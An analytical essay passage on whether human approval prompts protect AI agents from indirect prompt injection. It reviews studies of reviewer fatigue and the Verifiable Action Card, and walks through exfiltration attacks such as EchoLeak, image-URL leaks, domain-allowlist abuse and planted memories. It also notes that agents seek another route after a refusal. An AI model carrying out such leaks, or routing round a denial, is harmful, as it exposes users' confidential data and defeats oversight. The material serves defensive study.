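Approval therefore has to guarantee that the description matches the pending action, and that the system executes the action the person approved. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the first requirement as an equation. If θ(a) stands for the true details of the pending action a, and I for the user's typed request, the description σ should be a function g of those two alone. With a* for the action that the system finally executes, the two requirements are

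$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I), \qquad \theta(a^{*}) = \theta(a)$$

The description draws on the user's request to show whether the user named the recipient. It leaves out the model's account of what it is doing and any web page content that isn't part of the action itself, because a description drawn from untrusted text can mislead the reviewer.

Official guidance is less strict about showing reviewers an explanation. OWASP's sample preview includes one next to the action's inputs. AWS warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, and recommends giving them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. This context can help because a bare address and amount can be hard to judge, but the agent's reasoning may repeat what an attacker planted. One compromise is to put the action's true details first and show the explanation separately, labelled as unverified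 text from the model, though the label would help only if reviewers heeded it.

A reviewer can see an accurate description of a bad action and still not recognise that it is bad. If the assistant is about to send the order to the false address, the buyer sees that address but still has to know, or be able to check, that it doesn't belong to the supplier.

### How the Verifiable Action Card works

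Irshad and colleagues built their defence for agentic browsers, in which a model clicks and types on web pages for the user. Its principle comes from electronic signing and is called "what you see is what you sign". For example, a hardware wallet for cryptocurrency shows the payment on its own screen, so an attacker who controls the computer can't change what the owner reads.

Before the agent acts on a page element, the browser examines the element and any associated form. It applies fixed rules to determine whether the action would commit the user to something, for example by submitting a form or sending a message. It then reads the recipient, the amount, any file and the website that will receive the data directly from the pending action.

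Next, the browser compares these details with the user's typed request. It marks the action as elevated risk if

$$(r \text{ is external} \wedge r \notin I) \;\vee\; (m \notin I) \;\vee\; (I \text{ asks for no such commitment})$$

where r is the recipient, m is the amount, and ∉ means that the request doesn't mention it. An action without a recipient or an amount skips that part of the test. If the user asked only for a summary, any attempt to submit a form therefore counts as elevated risk. The comparison is a basic kind of taint tracking based on matching text, and Irshad and colleagues list more thorough tracking as future work. Their matching can miss a paraphrase or flag a legitimate recipient whom the user only implied.

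The browser displays the result on a card in its own interface, where the page can't alter it. The card shows the true details and whether they came from the user or the page. Refusing is the default choice. If the user's request accounts for everything, the browser asks for only one tap.

The last step is a second check as the browser sends the data. The web page can change after the user approves the action, so the browser compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. If either has changed, the browser cancels the action and shows the card again. The whole procedure needs no extra call to a language model, so most of the added delay is the time the user takes to answer.

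A purchasing assistant that calls an email tool directly would be easier to protect in one respect, because the call already contains the details in a structured form. But it would need a broader second check, because the main risks in a payment are the recipient and the amount, whereas an email can also do harm through its text or attachments. Checking only the address would miss a contract folder attached in place of an order form.

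### The results, and the programmed reviewer

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 local web pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks, such as paying a stated amount or sending a message to a named person. They counted an attack as successful only if the server recorded the malicious submission, regardless of what the agent reported. The table combines the results for five models.

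| Confirmation | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

Ordinary confirmation made little difference. The card stopped every attack and barely reduced the number of completed tasks, since the agents failed about a fifth of the tasks even without it. The models were only slightly more careful with the card. They still reached the malicious step in 76 percent of attack runs, compared with 83 percent without any confirmation, and the confirmation step stopped them there.

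The reviewer in the test was a program, not a person, and it applied a different rule to each kind of confirmation. With the ordinary dialog, it refused only if the description named an alarming action that was not part of the task. With the card, it refused every action marked as elevated risk. The 0 percent therefore means that the browser marked every attack that reached a card, apart from any that the second check stopped. It does not measure how often a person would read the warning and refuse. The 72 percent also depends on the rule used, and a suspicious buyer might do better or a hurried one worse.

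Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72 and 0 percent to the accuracy of the description. That seems too strong, because the card also showed the reviewer a risk warning that the ordinary dialog lacked. When they removed the labels that mark page text for the model, attack success stayed at 0 percent, but they did not test a card with the true details and no warning. Such a test would separate the value of accurate information from the value of a rule, set in advance, for what to refuse.

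Several of the samples were small. Of the 293 runs, 133 used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 used gpt-oss-120b. The other three models had between 7 and 20 runs each, on only some of the pages. In a separate trial of GPT-4.1, attack success also fell from 80 to 0 percent, with ten runs for each kind of confirmation.

Even the larger samples seem incomplete. Testing 24 pages three times in each of four setups, including the one without the labels, would take 288 runs per model, more than twice the number reported. Irshad and colleagues excluded runs without a conclusive outcome, including those where the model did nothing because its provider was limiting requests. If one setup had more exclusions than another, that could have affected the comparison, but probably not enough to explain a gap of over 70 points.

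The second check, at dispatch, has the least evidence. In one of the 13 attacks, a page changed the recipient after approval, and the check stopped it. Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic test of changing pages to future work. The card also doesn't cover data that leaks when an agent merely opens a web address, so the search containing a contract price might never produce a card.

The card also blocked no legitimate tasks, but the test pages were favourable to it. Each legitimate task either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. A buyer who asks the assistant to order bearings doesn't normally type the supplier's email address. The browser would therefore mark both the genuine order and the one to the false address as elevated risk, and the programmed reviewer would refuse both. A human buyer could approve the genuine order, but only by overriding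 the same warning that appears on the false one.

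## Whether reviewers notice dangerous requests

The programmed reviewer in the card experiment refused every request that its rule covered. A person is less predictable. A buyer who clicks "approve" may have only glanced at the dialog, or may have understood the request well enough to say which email is about to go to whom. Confirmation is a defence only if the buyer judges the request, by comparing the email with what they asked for and what they know, such as the address on last month's invoice. The application records the same click in all three cases.

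Confidence and attention are poor signs of judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the supplied checks missed a defect in the agent's code. The programmers fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks, and in 79 percent of the misses they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye tracking did not reliably separate successes from misses, but time did, with successes averaging 10.8 minutes and misses 5.8. Stronger programmers found more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Checking code is harder than checking an email, but a log showing that a dialog was open, or a reviewer's confidence, still seems weak evidence that anyone judged the request.

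### Anthropic's tester study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic classifier the default reviewer for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in support of the change.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission dialog showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands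 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would move the human rate by only about two percentage points either way. Using the testers alongside the classifier would have caught just six more commands, and 110 would have passed both.

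Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included a larger share of people who click quickly. Fatigue would also explain only a small part of the approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If everyone had stayed that alert, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6 to 17 percent.

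Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, their 5 percent refusal rate in long sessions is barely higher.

### What the approval statistics show

The other 97 percent of prompts get approved. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose a share d of all prompts is dangerous, and people refuse a share q of the dangerous prompts and a share f of the safe ones. The approval rate is then

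$$A = (1-d)(1-f) + d(1-q)$$

Even a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything a mostly well-behaved agent asks to do, so a high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are missing dangerous requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and reviewers refuse 3 percent of the safe ones, the overall approval rate is 96.9 percent when they catch every dangerous request and 97.0 percent when they catch none.

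Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but a developer can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The gap between 3 and 39 percent may partly reflect how much there is to disagree with in a plan.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue because they show people getting rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts the figure at 5 percent for rules that allow any command, and another 43 percent for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. About 62 percent of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and how observant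 the user is makes no difference in those sessions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions had gone through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Some users had accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

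### From coding prompts to a purchasing assistant

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a buyer spending the company's money, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. A buyer would also see far fewer approval requests. An assistant that asks only about outgoing email, payments and a few risky searches might do so a handful of times a day, which makes the early figure of 17 percent more relevant than the later 5 percent.

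The type of request also differs. A shell command can be hard to read, while most people can read an email. If a planted instruction made the assistant attach the contract folder to an email to a stranger, the buyer might notice it more easily than a tester noticed a dangerous command. The order to the false address would probably be harder to catch, because it matches what the buyer asked for except for one line, whereas Anthropic inserted commands that it considered clearly dangerous. The commands in the study did not come from planted documents, so the study can't show how people respond when an attack fits the task they have set.

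Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It chose the commands used to compare people with its own classifier and published the results in a product announcement. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but other commands could have produced a different gap. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous request among routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how often buyers would. Even a rough estimate of that rate helps a company decide whether asking for approval is worthwhile. In the earlier example of misdirected orders, the expected loss was $2 per order and a review cost 50 cents. A reviewer who caught 13.6 percent of bad orders would prevent an average loss of 27 cents per review, so the company would lose money by asking about every order.

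### When danger is common

People did much better in experiments where a large share of the requests were bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers twelve requests each, half of them malicious. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the malicious ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of 18 actions went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* missed a third of the threats, which made up about 34 percent of the commands.

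The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to frequency alone. The game's players, for example, knew they were looking for threats. But frequency plausibly contributes, because someone who has just seen two bad requests will examine the next one more closely. A purchasing assistant in real use is closer to Anthropic's setup, which had one dangerous request among many ordinary ones, and real attacks are probably even rarer.

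Suspicious reviewers can also block safe commands. Only 21 percent of the game's players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Others caught every threat partly by blocking almost every command. In an office, that would soon lead someone to turn the assistant off.

### Habituation

Approval fatigue probably combines several older problems. One is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also cites the vigilance decrement, in which performance declines during long periods of monitoring, and the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms weaken the response to later ones. A confirmation system that mostly stops harmless actions could produce all three.

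Research on security dialogs found similar behaviour long before agents existed. According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions they saw when installing phone apps. Böhme and Köpsell's 2010 field experiment found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when they resemble familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. A buyer who has spent years dismissing cookie notices may bring that habit to the assistant's first request, which could help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even when fresh.

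*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

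Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, though they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They argue that the drop in comments favours habituation, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Without a measure of how many defects the reviewers missed, the data can't show whether they became more careless or had good reason to trust the code more.

Interviews give some support to the explanation that reviewers miss dangerous requests because they aren't paying close attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

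### People supervising web agents

The purchasing assistant is more like a web agent than a coding agent, since it reads pages and acts on what it finds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts produced a wrong result. In another, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

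Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The misplaced confidence is still a concern, because a clearer display could make buyers think they had judged a request when they had only understood it.

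*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its 22 participants did some tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. When supervising the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four, where everyone avoided it either way, and less often in two, although the paper concludes that they did better in 14. They almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

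However, supervising the agent tended to narrow participants' attention to the item or browser tab it had chosen, and they reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone. They often avoided harm by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. That habit would help against a sudden search of the contract folder, but it would do little about the false address, because the assistant would use it in the course of a normal order.

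None of these participants faced a hijacked agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 303 people doing realistic office and everyday tasks. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when they were given only a general notice at the start. A constant reminder worked better and an alert that interrupted the work did best, but about three-quarters of the people who got the alert still noticed nothing. People with technical expertise did no better than others. Very few participants identified the attack itself.

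### Asking less often

If too many prompts cause fatigue, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. Yan's experiment compared three ways of handling the same 18 actions. "Overreach" means an action beyond what the task required.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
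| A model first lets harmless actions through | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Cutting the number of requests did not make people more careful. The screening model forwarded all seven overreaching actions to its group of reviewers, so they saw mostly bad requests, yet they approved slightly more of them than people who reviewed all 18 requests. Perhaps they assumed that the model had already removed anything dangerous. The difference is small, though, and the people who reviewed all 18 spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total, which leaves little time for fatigue to develop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would review requests from an assistant they use every day for a year.

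The poor result for standing rules is more surprising. Yan let each participant choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions when the requests arrived. Those who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the 67 percent leaves out some of the most cautious choices. But even counting everything that the rules blocked automatically, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action.

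Some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Excluding that action lowers the three approval rates to 32, 40 and 61 percent but keeps their order. Yan's participants were also dealing with an overeager agent, not an attacker, and nothing real was at stake.

### Giving the reviewer more to judge with

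Sometimes a reviewer can't judge a request because the evidence of danger is outside it. In one case that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the file. The request to send that file lists a permitted recipient and an ordinary attachment, so a reviewer could understand it fully and still have no reason to refuse.

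They compared four kinds of request, with 20 people for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

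Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. It is unclear whether the summary helped further, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests, in a test where half the requests were malicious. They also took twice as long as with the short description. Someone who receives dozens of requests a day may not keep up that effort, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing detailed information when tired or short of time.

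Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a project presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, makes reviewers show that they understand a request by typing a prediction of what the agent will do before they can approve it. The software then compares the prediction with what happens. It also counts how often people flag harmless requests, which Anthropic's report leaves out. Sabri has planned a pilot in high-school computer science classes, but the conference abstracts give no results. Typing a prediction would slow down a reflexive click, but it tests understanding more than judgement. A buyer could correctly predict that the assistant will email the false address and see nothing wrong with it.

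### Approving a plan instead of each action

Approving a whole plan at once replaces many small interruptions, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers already plan jointly with their agents, set limits in advance, monitor the work and review it afterwards. But *Waypoint* (2026) cautions that approving or editing a plan doesn't show how carefully someone read it. It also describes developers who treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and checked the code less.

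*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Half the tasks started with a flawed plan, which most participants trusted. Letting people edit the plans helped in one task, where the agent had put two actions into a single step and would have missed a payment. In four others, it made the plans worse, mainly because people changed plans that were already good. Overall, editing didn't help people judge when to trust a plan, and it didn't consistently improve the results.

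Plan review is also weak against indirect prompt injection because the buyer approves the plan before the assistant opens the supplier's page. A plan to look up the ordering address and send the order there reads the same whether or not somebody has tampered with the page. Approval could still help if the application then held the assistant to the plan and stopped it from opening the contract folder. The application could catch the false address only if the plan named the correct one. If the assistant reads the page before planning, the planted text can influence the plan itself.

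### Refusal as the default

Refusing by default blocks requests that nobody answers, but it does much less to protect a buyer who is used to clicking "approve", because approving takes one click whichever button the dialog highlights. None of the experiments with people described above isolated the effect of the default.

A refusal may not stop a dangerous request either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another route after someone denies a request. If a buyer had a 75 percent chance of refusing each version of a bad request, the chance of refusing three versions in a row would be 42 percent, unless the first one made the buyer more suspicious. An application could reduce this risk by ending the task after a refusal or blocking further attempts to reach the same recipient.

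A "never" rule is a stronger default because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the time. In Yan's experiment, such rules blocked 31 overreaching actions. The task never required the agent to read private information, so forbidding this wouldn't have hindered the work, but only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the day would require. A purchasing department, however, knows that buyers have no reason to send the whole contract folder to an outside address, so it can forbid the assistant to do so.

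## Harms that occur without any action to confirm

A rule against sending out the contract folder applies only when the assistant tries to send something. Suppose the buyer asks where to send an order and then places it by hand. The assistant only reads the supplier's page and writes an answer, and most confirmation systems treat both steps as safe. If the answer contains the false address, the attacker still gets the order. An assistant that only reads can also leak data, or save planted text that it trusts later.

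### A false answer

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues measured how often a single planted page gets into an answer in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They chose 56 subjects on which the web had little reliable information, published one page of made-up material about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

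Whether a planted page appeared in answers depended most on the site that hosted it. Pages on new sites that search engines had to discover never appeared, while pages on established sites appeared 56 percent of the time. Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page included any warning, so about 22 percent of all answers passed on made-up material without one. Asking sceptically made warnings more common, though Gemini's answers still included one only 29 percent of the time, and it had no reliable effect on whether the page appeared.

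The supplier's page is on an established site, and few pages would compete with a notice of a new address at first. However, Guerra and colleagues deliberately picked subjects with almost no other information available, whereas directories and old invoices may also list the supplier's real address. The study's rates are therefore a poor estimate for a purchasing assistant, which might do better if it searched widely or worse if it opened only the supplier's page.

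According to Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews*, scammers already post fake customer service numbers next to the names of banks and airlines on low-profile websites and forums. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, then present the numbers as genuine. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found the same problem in Perplexity. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, records that people were defrauded after trusting such numbers, although the entry's summary is AI-generated.

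### Why citations help only partly

A citation lets the buyer check where an address came from, but few people check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, who clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to AI Overviews. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

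Checking sources helps the people who do it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, especially when the interface also highlighted inconsistencies. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that some overreliance persisted. Citations can also make claims more persuasive, though of the four citation designs tested in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), only a permanent sidebar of sources increased people's agreement with the claims.

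Even a diligent buyer would probably accept the false address, because the citation leads to the page that the attacker edited. Software that compares answers with their sources would miss it for the same reason. Such software could catch claims that the cited pages do not support. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that 11.0 percent were unsupported in this way.

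Input sanitisation would not stop this harm because the sentence is visible. Output sanitisation, which cleans the model's reply before the interface displays it, would not remove the address because it looks ordinary. The developer could widen the definition of a sensitive action to include showing an address or bank details, and ask the buyer to verify them each time. This would interrupt almost every question about ordering, usually to query the details the buyer had asked for. Warning the buyer only when an address differs from the company's records would cause far fewer interruptions, but the company has no record for a new supplier.

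### EchoLeak

A reply can also leak data as soon as it appears on the screen. Many chat interfaces let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To display an image, the browser requests it from the server given in the image's web address, and that address can contain extra text. If a planted instruction makes the model write a contract price into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the price reaches the attacker when the browser requests the image. The model has only written a reply, so the application has no tool call to hold for approval.

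Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts. The attacker sends an employee an email containing the planted instruction. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, the retriever brings that email into the prompt together with internal documents. Copilot then writes confidential details into an image address, and the employee's browser requests the image without the employee clicking anything.

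Copilot had three defences that should have prevented this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attacker's text read like a normal business request to the employee. A filter removed external links from replies but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could go out through Microsoft's own systems.

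Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, although *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

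Less is public about exactly what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked form of link from incoming external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Excluding an email prevents it from influencing Copilot's answer, although Copilot might miss useful information. Stripping images and links from emails is less reliable, because a model can write an image address that was never in the email. Removing hidden text would also have been unreliable, because an instruction worded as a business request can be visible.

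### Cleaning the model's output

Gemini does not display external images in its replies, so EchoLeak's method would not work on it, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Gemini also uses Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, to find suspicious links and replace them with a notice. The ban on images is the stronger measure because it applies whatever the model writes. Link redaction works only if Safe Browsing recognises the attacker's site, and it may not recognise a new one.

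Microsoft also uses fixed rules to block leaks through images. It introduced them after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a leak, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

Lists of approved domains have failed in other products since EchoLeak. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, that could let an attacker obtain the contents of dozens of private emails. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data sent to it in a web address. The company fixed the flaw.

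Timing can also defeat a sanitiser. Varonis, a security company, found that an image in a Copilot search reply could load before the sanitiser had processed the reply. The request then went through Bing's image search, which was on the approved list. The Next Web reported that the attack, called SearchLeak, needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. An application that displays replies while the model is still writing them therefore has to hold back every image until the sanitiser has finished.

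Checkmarx, another security company, reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing an image leak in Copilot Chat because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability.

Links are less dangerous than images as long as someone has to click them. But messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can load a linked page automatically to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company with the same name as the filter described earlier, warns that this removes the need for a click. If the purchasing assistant posts its answers in a chat channel, the developer has to turn off previews or remove untrusted links before posting.

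Output sanitisation is the best of the three remedies for leaks through the display. If the buyer had to approve each image, a page with a dozen product photographs would produce a dozen requests, and few buyers could judge an image address. Blocking external images would remove the product photographs, but the developer could avoid much of this loss by saving copies when the crawler first fetches the page and letting the model refer to them by number. The model would then not need to write image addresses, and the browser would load pictures only from the company's own server.

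### Leaks through searches and page requests

Sanitising a model's reply does not protect data that leaves before the model writes the reply. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini sent a user's saved information and location to an outside server by opening a web page. Gemini showed no confirmation prompt, and its protections against leaks through images did not apply to the browsing tool. Google has since changed the tool to prevent this attack.

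Other agents have had similar flaws. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), a malicious website made a test agent look up internal company data and send it out with the same web search tool that had found the site. *Takedown* (2025) found that one of several coding agents it examined fetched web pages without approval, which was enough to leak the files a programmer had open. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The request that leaked the data came from the research agent's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it.

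Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, would leak data in this way. The user asked only for a summary of a page. The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, and counted an attack as successful when data reached their server. This happened in 423 of 480 runs (88 percent) and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks the summary looked normal, so checking only the reply would have missed them.

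Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by placing the secret directly in the prompt, giving the model almost no other instructions and testing no large commercial model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's training makes it refuse in most cases known to the company, although one attack reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. The comparison between defences is probably more useful than the 88 percent figure. Each row below comes from 30 runs.

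| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system's instructions | 67% |
| Markers around web content | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

The list worked because the application checked each address after the model requested it, so the check didn't depend on whether the page had misled the model. Filters that looked for secrets in the address also let nothing through, but the model tried to send data in only 23 percent of runs with one filter and in none with another. A filter that acts after the model makes a request shouldn't change how often the model tries, so something else may have differed between the tests.

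A list of permitted domains is harder to apply in a purchasing department than in a test, because buyers need to find suppliers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, and that frequent false alarms train people to click through warnings. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, gathered by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can open an indexed address automatically. For any other address, OpenAI's software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user.

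An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the buyer's contract price. But the choice of address can still reveal something. If an attacker can steer the agent to any one of N public pages and see which one it requests, a single visit conveys at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information. For 1,000 pages that is about 10 bits, which is enough for a three-digit price. Microsoft gives the smallest case, in which an outsider learns one bit by seeing whether the agent calls a tool at all. Ordinary browsing might reveal things too, and *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies what websites can learn about a user's questions and interests from the pages an agent chooses to visit.

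Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Its author, who reported an image leak in ChatGPT in 2023, suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session. The author also worries that some developers may forget to use the check, since the macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of it.

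Input sanitisation would remove some of the carriers that Lan and colleagues used, such as page descriptions, but their attack worked just as well from body text. Widening the definition of a sensitive action helps more. Asking the buyer to confirm every page request would remove much of the benefit of automation, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and the buyer often couldn't tell a legitimate request from a malicious one. OpenAI's narrower rule treats a request as sensitive only if the address is unfamiliar. The purchasing assistant would still produce some false alarms under this rule, because pages that a supplier's site generates on demand, such as stock results for one size of bearing, are often missing from public indexes. Search queries need a separate check because the danger is in the search terms. In Deep Research, OpenAI also applies its safeguard to searches, either showing the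 user the information that would be sent or blocking the search.

### Planted memories

Some assistants save notes between conversations, so that a buyer doesn't have to repeat which suppliers the company prefers. A sentence from a web page can end up in these notes and reappear weeks later with no sign of where it came from.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, published in August 2026, describes a scenario from X-Labs, the research group of the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a firm as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact about the organisation. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm.

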